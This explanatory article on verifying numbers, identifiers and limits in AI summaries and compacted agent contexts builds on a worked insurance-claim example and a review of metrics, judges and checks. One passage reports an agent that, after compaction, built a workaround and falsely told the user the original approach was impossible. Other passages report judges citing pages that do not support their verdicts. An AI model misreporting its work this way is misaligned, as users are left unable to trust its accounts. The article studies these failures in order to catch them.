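The training data was seriously flawed because many "verified" figures had no support in the text the network was given. Each human summary was the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the network was given only the rest of the article. Fewer than 16% of the test summaries had quantities that also appeared in the rest of the article. Every swapped figure did appear there, so a network could do fairly well on this test by labelling figures as verified when they were missing from the text.

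The gains from re-ranking were small. For BART, the strongest of three summarisers, the combined score for word overlap with the human summary rose from 44.6 to 44.8. Three volunteers also compared pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. They all agreed on 19 pairs and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them, which could easily be chance. In one of those 12, a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%, according to the article. HERMAN ranked "will increase by 9.5%" above "will increase by 9%". Both are wrong, because the increase was 3.5 percentage points. HERMAN's choice has the right digits but presents the new rate as the size of the increase.

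White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, looked for a cause of numerical errors inside eight summarisers of that generation. Each had an encoder, which turned the source into vectors, and a decoder, which wrote the summary from them. White trained small networks to recover numbers from the encoders' vectors, such as 0.103 from the vectors for "10.3%". On percentages up to 99.9%, the typical error was 4.6 for the best encoder and 11.7 for the worst, compared with 9.4 for random vectors. Most encoders beat random vectors on most tasks, but none did consistently well.

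White infers that poor encoding contributes to invented figures but did not test this. A model can also copy the characters "10.3%" without representing the number's size. Current models seem to read figures much better, since Sonnet 4.5 could find almost any one of 7,000 drug measurements in its context.

### The Quantity Hallucination Index

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give quantities a score of their own. Their Quantity Hallucination Index, published in September, compares the source, the generated summary and a reference summary written by a person. A program extracts the quantities from all three and pairs each with a nearby noun phrase, so that it can tell a purchase price of $4.2 billion from revenue of $4.2 billion. It then puts the figures into a standard form, in which "2,500" equals "2.5K". Two quantities match if any of four rules accepts them:

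- **Exact:** the values are identical in standard form.
- **Tolerance:** the values are within 5% of each other.
- **Derived:** the value follows by arithmetic from figures in the source, as a half-year total follows from two quarters.
- **Calendar:** the dates agree once the program has converted phrases such as "last Tuesday".

The index combines five factors. In the table, I, R and G are the sets of quantities in the source, the reference and the generated summary, and n is the number of members in a set.

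| Factor | Intended meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| E | Source figures that both summaries contain | 3n(I∩R∩G) / (n(I) + n(R) + n(G)) |
| P | Agreement with the reference | 2n(R∩G) / (n(R) + n(G)) |
| O | Figures copied from the source but not in the reference | 2n(I∩G) / (n(I) + n(G)) |
| N | Invented figures | Share of G found in neither I nor R |
| L | Figures the summary missed | (n(R) − n(I∩R) + n(I∩R∩G)) / (n(R) + n(G)) |

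The score, which is supposed to be higher for a more faithful summary, is

(e^E + e^P) / (e^E + e^P + e^O + e^N + e^L).

The printed formula gives a score of only 0.50 when the source and both summaries contain exactly the same figures, because E, P and O are then 1, N is 0 and L is 0.5. Even with E and P at 1 and the other factors at 0, the score would be only 0.64, so the formula cannot produce the 0.95 that Katwe and colleagues report for a summary with correct quantities.

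One problem is that O penalises every figure copied from the source, even those that the reference also contains. L should fall when the summary keeps more of the reference's figures, but it rises instead, perhaps because of a misprint.

An agent compacting its context has no reference summary, and without one the index can't distinguish copied figures from invented ones. E, P and L are then all 0. If the summary copies every figure in the source, O is 1 and N is 0. If it invents every figure, O is 0 and N is 1. The score is 2/(4 + e), or about 0.30, in both cases.

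The evidence that the index works is also weak. Katwe and colleagues tested it against human ratings of 16 older summarisers on 100 news articles. The summarisers' average index scores correlated at 0.39 with their average human ratings, which could be chance with only 16 summarisers. Those ratings also covered qualities such as coherence and fluency. For factual consistency alone the correlation was 0.07, and across individual summaries it was 0.08.

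### The four rules on the insurance file

The matching rules are more useful than the formula, and the burst-pipe claim shows where each one breaks down.

| Rule | Correctly accepts | Wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "58350" for the bill of $58,350 | $500,000 as the limit for water damage |
| Tolerance | A bill of "about $58,000" | A water-damage limit of $52,000 |
| Derived | A loss of $55,850 after the deductible | A payment of $47,500 |
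| Calendar | "Saturday" in the email of 16 March as 14 March | "Yesterday" in that email as 19 March, if the program counts from the date of the summary |

The limit of $52,000 is only 4% too high, but an agent relying on it would overpay by $2,000. The payment of $47,500 is correctly calculated as $50,000 less $2,500, but this policy requires the steps in a different order. The $500,000 passes because the index uses the noun phrases only to choose between several possible matches. The program has already recorded what each figure refers to, so it could catch this error by requiring the phrases to agree.

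The tolerance rule works worst on identifiers. If the program reads the end of the claim number as a quantity, 0048371 differs from the correct 0048317 by about 0.1% and passes. So do the 4,829 other wrong numbers from 0045902 to 0050732. A year read as a plain number has the same problem, since anything from 1925 to 2127 is within 5% of 2026.

An identifier is a name even when it is written in digits, so it has to match character by character. One wrong digit may turn it into the number of another customer's claim. The match must include any leading zeros, which conversion to a standard number would remove. An amount can lose its comma or currency sign, but its value should match exactly unless the later step can tolerate rounding.

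A check with a 5% tolerance also becomes weaker as the source grows, because an amount in the summary passes if it is within 5% of any figure in the source. With about 140 suitably spaced figures in the source, every amount from $1 to $1 million would pass, and a long company filing can contain far more figures than that.

Suppose a reference summary gives all six values in the insurance file correctly. A generated summary that does the same scores 0.50 on the index. The bad summary, with its swapped digits, wrong limit and invented deadline, scores 0.48 if "March 2026" counts as a match for 14 March, and 0.45 if it doesn't.

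### Recall and precision

Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of the needed values that a reader can recover from the summary. Precision is the share of the summary's values that are correct. A summary that gave only the repair bill, correctly, would have perfect precision but a recall of one in six, while a copy of the whole file would have perfect recall.

The bad summary states six values: the claim number, the month, the bill, the deductible, the limit and the deadline. The file also has six: the claim number, the date, the bill, the deductible and two limits. The results depend on whether the check only matches strings or also compares what each value refers to.

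| | String search | With meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Precision | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The summary keeps only the bill and the deductible intact. String search also counts the $500,000 as a match, although the summary assigns it to the wrong limit. "March 2026" is true, so it counts towards precision, but it omits the day, so it doesn't count towards recall.

Deciding which values a summary needs matters as much as deciding how to match them. To calculate the payment, an agent needs the bill, the deductible and the water-damage limit. The summary has two of these three, so recall is 67%, twice the recall for the whole file, but the payment is still wrong. A list of the missing values would be more useful here than the percentage.

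Researchers have long used similar measures for names. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) defines source-precision as the share of names in a summary that also appear in the source. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) applies the same idea to Indian court judgments, and cautions that the result depends on the program used to recognise names. Likewise, if an extraction program misses an amount or docket number in a summary, an error in that figure does not lower the score.

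### Asking the summary questions

Zeng's relay measured recall both by searching for strings and by having a model answer questions. String search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but questions can also catch figures attached to the wrong item. For example, a model given only the bad summary will wrongly answer "What is the limit for water damage?" with $500,000.

Questions can detect errors only in the figures they cover. A set written from the insurance file would cover both limits but not the invented deadline, because the file contains no deadline. To measure precision, an evaluator has to write the questions from the summary and look for the answers in the source. The file has no answer to "By when must the insurer pay?", which shows that the deadline was invented.

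The model answering the questions can also add its own errors or hide those in the summary. If the summary omits a common value, the model may guess it correctly. Unusual values, like the retry limit of 7 in Zahn and Chana's project rules, expose such guesses because the common value would be wrong. The model must also be allowed to answer that the value isn't in the summary.

### Asking a model to find the errors

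A developer can also give a model both texts and ask it what is wrong, instead of writing questions. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from autumn 2024 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked a spreadsheet of details extracted from ten documents. The researchers had entered a wrong publication date for every document. The model caught one and confirmed the other nine as correct. Across all types of planted error, it found 2 of 39. It also approved three out-of-place sentences, and for two of them it cited pages where they did not appear.

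The detection rate is a poor guide to current models because that model is very old and had to check many fields across five documents at a time. The false page references are still a reason to open the cited page before accepting a judge's verdict.

Newer judges find wrong numbers much more often. *LongNovel* (2026) tested models on summaries of fiction, some with planted errors and others with errors models had made naturally. The sources ran from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 identified 82.8% of the numerical errors but only 36.3% of the cases where events were in the wrong order. It received credit only if its explanation pointed to the actual error.

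A judge can also reach a high detection rate by flagging everything. For *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) changed single figures in the accounts of 43 large American companies, mostly by 0.5% to 20%. Models then judged whether each set of accounts was consistent. This task differs from comparing a summary with its source, but it includes unaltered accounts, so it also measures false alarms. Seven of 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, caught all 62 errors but also flagged all 43 correct sets of accounts. Two more flagged 41 of the 43 correct sets.

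The models' arithmetic was usually right. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported that this conflicted with the stated current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts had left out the other current assets. Panda's prompt encouraged this mistake by listing sums to check without saying that some items might be missing. A conventional program had a similar problem. With 15 carefully chosen checks, it raised no false alarms but found only about half of the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 checks, it flagged everything.

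Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, finding all 62 errors with no false alarms. But some of the altered figures had decimals that could make them easier to spot, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms.

The form of the judge's answer also matters, because a score alone can leave out most of what the judge found. In *PaperAnchor*, Claude models reviewed research papers in which five figures contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong figures, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two scores for the same unaltered paper.

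### Testing a detector with planted errors

All of these tests except part of *LongNovel* used planted errors. A researcher starts with a text known to be correct, changes a value and records the change, and so doesn't have to search for natural errors or argue about what counts as one. For the burst-pipe claim, the researcher could plant each of the five kinds of error by deleting the water-damage limit, swapping two digits of the claim number, shortening the date to a month, exchanging the two limits or adding a deadline. A detector should have a separate score for each kind, because a string search that catches every swapped digit will miss every exchanged limit.

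The way researchers plant an error affects how hard it is to find. *BabelJudge* (2026) changes numbers by random amounts, which can leave traces like Panda's decimals. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes the value in the source passages and leaves the answer alone, so the answer carries no such traces. In the insurance example, the summary would still give a water-damage limit of $50,000, but the policy would now set it at $52,000. The judge can only find the error by comparing the two texts. The researcher must change every mention of the limit in the policy, or the source will contradict itself.

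Each planted error also needs a correct counterpart. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges noticed that an answer cited an outdated technical standard. It paired each faulty answer with the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the standard was still in force. A judge that objected to every old document would fail the pair because it would also reject the correct answer. The study counted a fault as caught only if the judge said a newer document had replaced the old one. A test of figures could likewise require the judge to identify which value is wrong.

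Shah and colleagues' main result is that an incomplete record can make a judge miss faults. When they added a record of replacements that lacked the relevant entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from catching 23 of 24 faults to catching 1, and GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9, although both models still had the two documents. An earlier summary is also an incomplete record, so a judge given it alongside the source may trust the summary too much.

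Planted-error tests often contain far more errors than real summaries do, which makes a detector's warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong figures and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 figures are wrong, it flags 475, and 450 of those warnings (95%) are justified. If 4% are wrong, it flags 84, and 36 of those warnings (43%) are justified. That rate is realistic for some tasks. In *PaperAnchor*, two model auditors agreed that 13 of 300 figures added by writing agents were wrong.

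The errors that models make on their own can also be harder to catch than planted ones. One agent in *PaperAnchor* reported a difference of 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24. Another counted 14 data series instead of 12 because it included two variants. Claude Opus caught nearly all the planted errors in a separate part of the study, but an Opus audit caught 9 of the 16 natural errors that people found by recalculating the figures, with 3 false alarms. With a looser threshold, it caught 12, with 10 false alarms.

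A program that looked for each figure among the stored results caught only 3 of the 16. The research files held thousands of values or more, so a wrong figure often matched something. When the researchers shifted every decimal in a paper, most of the shifted figures still had a plausible match.

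## Checking exact values before a summary replaces the original

The best time to check a summary is before it replaces the original, while the software can still reject it and keep the full text. Bud Ecosystem, which makes software for running agents, has built such a check into its compaction system. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, October 2026), the company's own description of the system, reports that every summary the system applied had passed the check.

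### How the Bud system works

When an agent's context passes a set length, the software has a model write a briefing in the background while the agent carries on with its full history. The briefing covers the goal, labelled facts and identifiers, finished and pending work, and the next step. A program then checks the briefing's "critical literals" (file paths, identifiers, error lines and numbers) against the source and removes any that no source contains. The software discards a background briefing if it fails this check and otherwise starts using it on the next turn. It keeps the original history in storage either way.

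VG and PS tested the system on 100 programming tasks using Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and a context window of about 49,000 tokens. The software applied 134 compactions in 75 sessions. All the compactions passed, with an average recall of 1.000 for critical values and no invented values.

That perfect record is weak evidence of how well the model wrote the briefings, because the software wrote 132 of the 134 in the background and would have discarded any of those that failed instead of counting them. The number of rejected briefings would be a better guide, but the paper doesn't report it. Its timing data cover 207 briefings, of which 134 took effect and 19 finished after their session's last turn. The other 54 could be rejections, or they could come from runs outside the count of 134.

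The paper also leaves unclear which values counted as critical, since it lists the types but gives no rule for choosing among them. On average, a compaction shortened the conversation from 24,700 tokens to 11,400, including a 2,300-token briefing. If the rest stayed as it was, each briefing replaced about 15,600 tokens, nearly seven times its own length. Most of that would have been code and test output, full of line numbers, timings and paths. A 2,300-token briefing could hardly contain them all, so the recall figure must refer to a smaller selection. If the program selected only values already in the briefing, recall would be perfect by definition.

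In long sessions, the agent solved 52.9% of tasks with compaction and 41.2% without it. VG and PS didn't compare compaction with and without the check, so their results don't show whether the check contributed to the gain. They attribute the gain to the space compaction frees in the context window. A single stretch of reasoning used up the rest of the window in 102 of 200 sessions without compaction, compared with 85 of 200 with it.

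In a test of an earlier version of the system, LFM2.5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote its own summaries and produced a usable one in only 13 of 62 attempts (21%). The other 49 times, the software used a skeleton of the history built by fixed rules instead. The paper doesn't define "usable", so some of the failures may not have involved wrong values. With the fallback, the model still answered 33.5% of questions about past sessions correctly, compared with 24.7% when the software simply cut off older messages and 17.6% with a 32,000-token history.

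### A literal check in six steps

A literal check is a program that compares the exact values in a summary with those in its source. A developer could write one along these lines:

1. List the values that later steps will need, such as the claim number, the date of loss, the bill, the deductible and the water-damage limit.
2. Extract every amount, date, identifier and file path from the original text.
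3. Have the model write the summary, and extract its values in the same way.
4. Flag every value in the summary that is not in the original.
5. Flag every needed value that is not in the summary.
6. If there are any flags, send them back to the model with the relevant passages and check its next attempt. After three failures, keep the original text.

When the model summarises an earlier summary, the second step must still check values against the original, because a check against the earlier summary would miss any error copied from it. Bud's model writes each briefing from the previous briefing and the messages since then, and the paper doesn't specify whether the previous briefing counts as a source.

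Applied to the bad summary of the burst-pipe claim, the procedure gives these results:

| Error in the summary | Step 4: is it in the original? | Step 5: is anything missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration: claim number ends in 371, not 317 | Flagged | Correct number flagged as missing |
| Invention: payment deadline of 30 April 2026 | Flagged | No flag |
| Omission: no water-damage limit of $50,000 | No flag | $50,000 flagged as missing |
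| Coarsening: "March 2026" for 14 March 2026 | No flag | 14 March flagged as missing |
| Misattachment: $500,000 as the water-damage limit | No flag | No flag |

The check depends heavily on the list of needed values. If the developer had left the date of loss and the water-damage limit off the list, the check would have missed both the omission and the coarsening. A claims department can write such a list in advance because every claim needs much the same values, but it is much harder to predict which values a programming agent will need.

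The program also has to compare whole values. If it removes the commas and searches the summary for "50000", it will find those characters inside "500000" and wrongly report that the water-damage limit is there.

### A corrected summary that still causes an overpayment

What the software does with a flagged value matters too. Deleting the invented deadline solves that problem, but deleting the wrong claim number leaves the summary with no claim number at all. The alteration has become an omission. It is better to have the model try again. Suppose it writes this:

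> Claim CLM-2026-0048317 concerns a burst pipe on 14 March 2026. The repair bill was $58,350, and the $2,500 deductible comes off the loss first. The policy limits are $500,000 for water damage and $50,000 for other losses.

In this version, the model has swapped the two limits, so the agent will still pay $55,850 instead of $50,000. The check raises no flags because every value in the summary is in the file and every needed value is in the summary, which a string comparison scores as perfect precision and recall.

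To catch the swap, the program has to check each value together with its label. The model could write the needed values on separate lines, such as "water-damage limit: $50,000", and the program could compare each line with a record that uses the same labels. This works well if the insurer's database already has a field for the water-damage limit. If a model has to fill in the record from the policy, it could swap the limits then, and the check would require the wrong values.

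Outdated values also pass the check. Suppose the contractor finds an error and sends a corrected invoice for $48,350. Both invoices are now in the file, so a summary that gives the old bill of $58,350 passes step 4, and the agent pays the $50,000 limit instead of the correct $45,850. If nobody has updated the list of needed values, the check will also flag a correct summary for leaving out the old bill. Each record needs a date and some way to mark a value as replaced.

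A strict check also raises false alarms. It would flag $55,850, the loss after the deductible, because that figure isn't in the file, even though it is correct and useful. To avoid this, the program would have to accept values derived by arithmetic, which carries the risks of looser matching rules.

### What rejected summaries cost

Comparing strings takes a computer almost no time, but writing another summary can be slow. Qwen3.8-27B took a median of 161 seconds to write each one on a high-end graphics processor. When VG and PS limited sessions to 60 turns or 45 minutes, compaction no longer helped, and the agent solved 59 of 120 tasks with it and 63 without it. A smaller model would write summaries faster, but the 1.2-billion-parameter model's results show that using too small a model is risky.

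Maximem, another company, sells a memory service that tests whether key information is still recoverable after each compaction and retries with less compression if the score is too low. Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, describes the service but keeps the test itself secret, so outsiders can't judge which errors it would catch. The paper does give a formula for the cost. If an agent's context stays near W tokens for N turns, and every p turns the software spends c × W tokens on compacting and checking, the total is

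N × W × (1 + c/p).

Dadhich uses c = 2 and p = 8, which adds 25% to the cost of running the agent, assuming each compaction has a fixed cost. If each attempt passes the check with probability q, independently of the others, the software needs 1/q attempts on average, and the extra cost becomes c/(p × q). That is 28% with a 90% pass rate and 119% with a pass rate of 13 in 62.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic for Maximem's method, because a less compressed summary has more room for the missing values and should pass more easily. In long conversations, compaction with checking can still reduce the total number of tokens processed. With 500 new tokens per turn and W at 4,000, an agent that re-reads its entire history processes about 2.5 million tokens over 100 turns. An agent that uses compaction processes 500,000 at Dadhich's overhead and about 880,000 at the higher one.

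### Storing facts under a key

Some systems avoid the problem by storing important facts outside the summary. Zahn and Chana store each fact in a database as a subject, a property, a value and its source. The burst-pipe file might produce the record "water damage, limit, $50,000, policy". A program files the record under a key made from the subject and property. When the agent needs the limit, it requests that key and gets the value exactly as stored, however many times the software has compacted the conversation. Summarising can't separate the value from its label because the record holds both.

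In the test with 7,000 drug measurements, each question cost $0.002 with this store and $0.57 with the whole list in the context. The store would save much less compared with a short summary, which also costs far less to process than the whole list.

The main weakness is that a model still has to turn conversations and documents into records. This was easy for the drug measurements because they had a regular form, which insurance policies lack. If the model wrongly recorded $500,000 as a policy's limit for water damage, every lookup of that limit would return the wrong figure.

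The agent also has to request the right record. If it doesn't know the exact key, it usually has to search by meaning, and the database returns the records whose wording is most similar to the question. Zahn and Chana tested this with nearly identical facts, such as how strongly the cancer drug erlotinib inhibits two different proteins. The right fact came first only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random from the similar ones. When the search results have an average similarity to one another above 0.85, their program ignores the ranking and looks for an exact match on subject and property, which raised the score to 100%. A search is likely to confuse the general limit and the water-damage limit in one policy in the same way, and the exact match only helps if the agent's question specifies water damage.

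An agent is unlikely to search for a fact without some sign that the store might contain it. *Knowing the Store* (2026) tested whether a short description of the store's contents helps a model judge what is there. When the model had to distinguish stored facts from facts the user had never had, the description raised its score from 0.55 to 0.88, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5. In another comparison, replacing the description with one of a different user's store lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. The description therefore has to stay up to date, or it could steer the agent away from facts that are in the store.

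### Keeping the original and telling the agent

Many agent systems already store the full original, so keeping it takes little extra work, but the agent has to open it at the right moment. Developers can encourage this by adding a notice of what the software removed and where to find it.

Woolford and Suzuki tested a compaction method for the coding agent Pi. The method keeps every user message and everything the agent wrote to the user, word for word. It shortens each tool call to a brief signature and removes the tool results and the agent's private reasoning. It also includes a detailed notice listing the kinds of content removed, with an instruction to distinguish the agent's earlier claims from the evidence for them. A second agent can search the full record on request.

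The test replayed a real session in which an agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After a compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. With their own method, the agent kept to its plan about twice as often as with Pi's usual summary or another popular method. Without compaction, it kept to the plan in all 15 runs.

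The notice may have had little effect. When Woolford and Suzuki removed it but kept the rest of the method, the agent stuck to its plan somewhat less often, but the difference could be due to chance. They tested only one session, and measured whether a plan survived, not whether numbers did. The method would preserve a spending limit that the user had typed, but it removes tool results, where most exact values are found. The agent would have to use the search tool to get those values back, and Woolford and Suzuki warn that weaker models are less able to notice what is missing.

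A general notice also gives the agent no specific reason to doubt the $500,000. A standing instruction to reopen the policy before every payment would work better, because it doesn't rely on the agent suspecting an error. The developer could pin the instruction so that compaction doesn't remove it. Reopening the policy adds one lookup per payment, which is minor compared with an overpayment of $5,850.

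### Compressing only the prose

Another option is to compress the explanations in a tool result and leave its exact values unchanged, as He and colleagues do with soft tokens. They use two measurements taken partway through the model's processing to decide which words to merge into a soft token.

The first uses the model's internal state, a running record of what it has read so far. If v is the content that a token would add to this record and v̂ is what the record already predicts, the measurement is

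size of (v − v̂) / size of v.

A result near zero means the token adds almost nothing new. The second measurement is a similar comparison after the model has read the whole tool result, in case later text has overwritten the earlier content. The method merges a token only if it scores low on both measurements and isn't a protected value.

These measurements can't replace explicit protection of exact values, since the agent completed far fewer tasks when the researchers turned it off. He and colleagues acknowledge that the program for recognising exact values can miss some. The protection also doesn't cover ordinary words, so the method could keep "$50,000" and still merge "for water damage" into a soft token.

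The method cut the computation for attention by up to about 60% and needs no extra training. But it works only with models that keep this kind of running record, and only if the developer can change how the model runs. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet can't add the method, but it could apply the same idea to text by having a program copy the amounts and their surrounding sentences while a model summarises the rest.

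### How much a human reviewer can catch

Many companies rely on people to find the remaining errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 working agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. But a summary can change what its reader remembers, so even somebody who has read the insurance file may miss errors in its summary.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a short animated video of a car approaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction, and others saw a yield sign. One to two days later, the participants read a summary of the video and answered questions about what they had seen in the video. Among the 328 people analysed, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary gave the wrong sign.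 The question had two possible answers, so more than half of the second group chose the sign from the summary.

Almost all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether it was day or night in the video, so they had not simply forgotten it. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that telling people an AI had written the summary made no difference.

*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that the researchers planted the wrong sign on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real summaries have this effect. The participants also couldn't replay the video and had to remember it rather than check the summary, so the result gives little evidence about a reviewer who has the policy open. It suggests that a claims handler who read the policy on Monday shouldn't approve a summary from memory on Wednesday. Swapping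 a stop sign for a yield sign is much like swapping two policy limits, because both versions are plausible and nothing else in the text looks wrong.

Access to the original doesn't guarantee a good review either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in the work but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In the burst-pipe claim, a generic check would be to redo the subtraction and find it correct. It would be more useful to find the sentence in the policy that sets the water-damage limit.

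Software can take the reviewer straight to that sentence. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that splits a summary into single claims and links each one to passages in the source. A model labels the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or insufficient, and the reviewer can read the passage and overrule the label. A reviewer checking the claim that the policy covers water damage up to $500,000 would see the sentence about the general limit and could spot the mismatch. Because the links start from claims in the summary, they can't lead to a limit that the summary leaves out. To find an omitted limit, the reviewer needs the list of missing values from the literal check.
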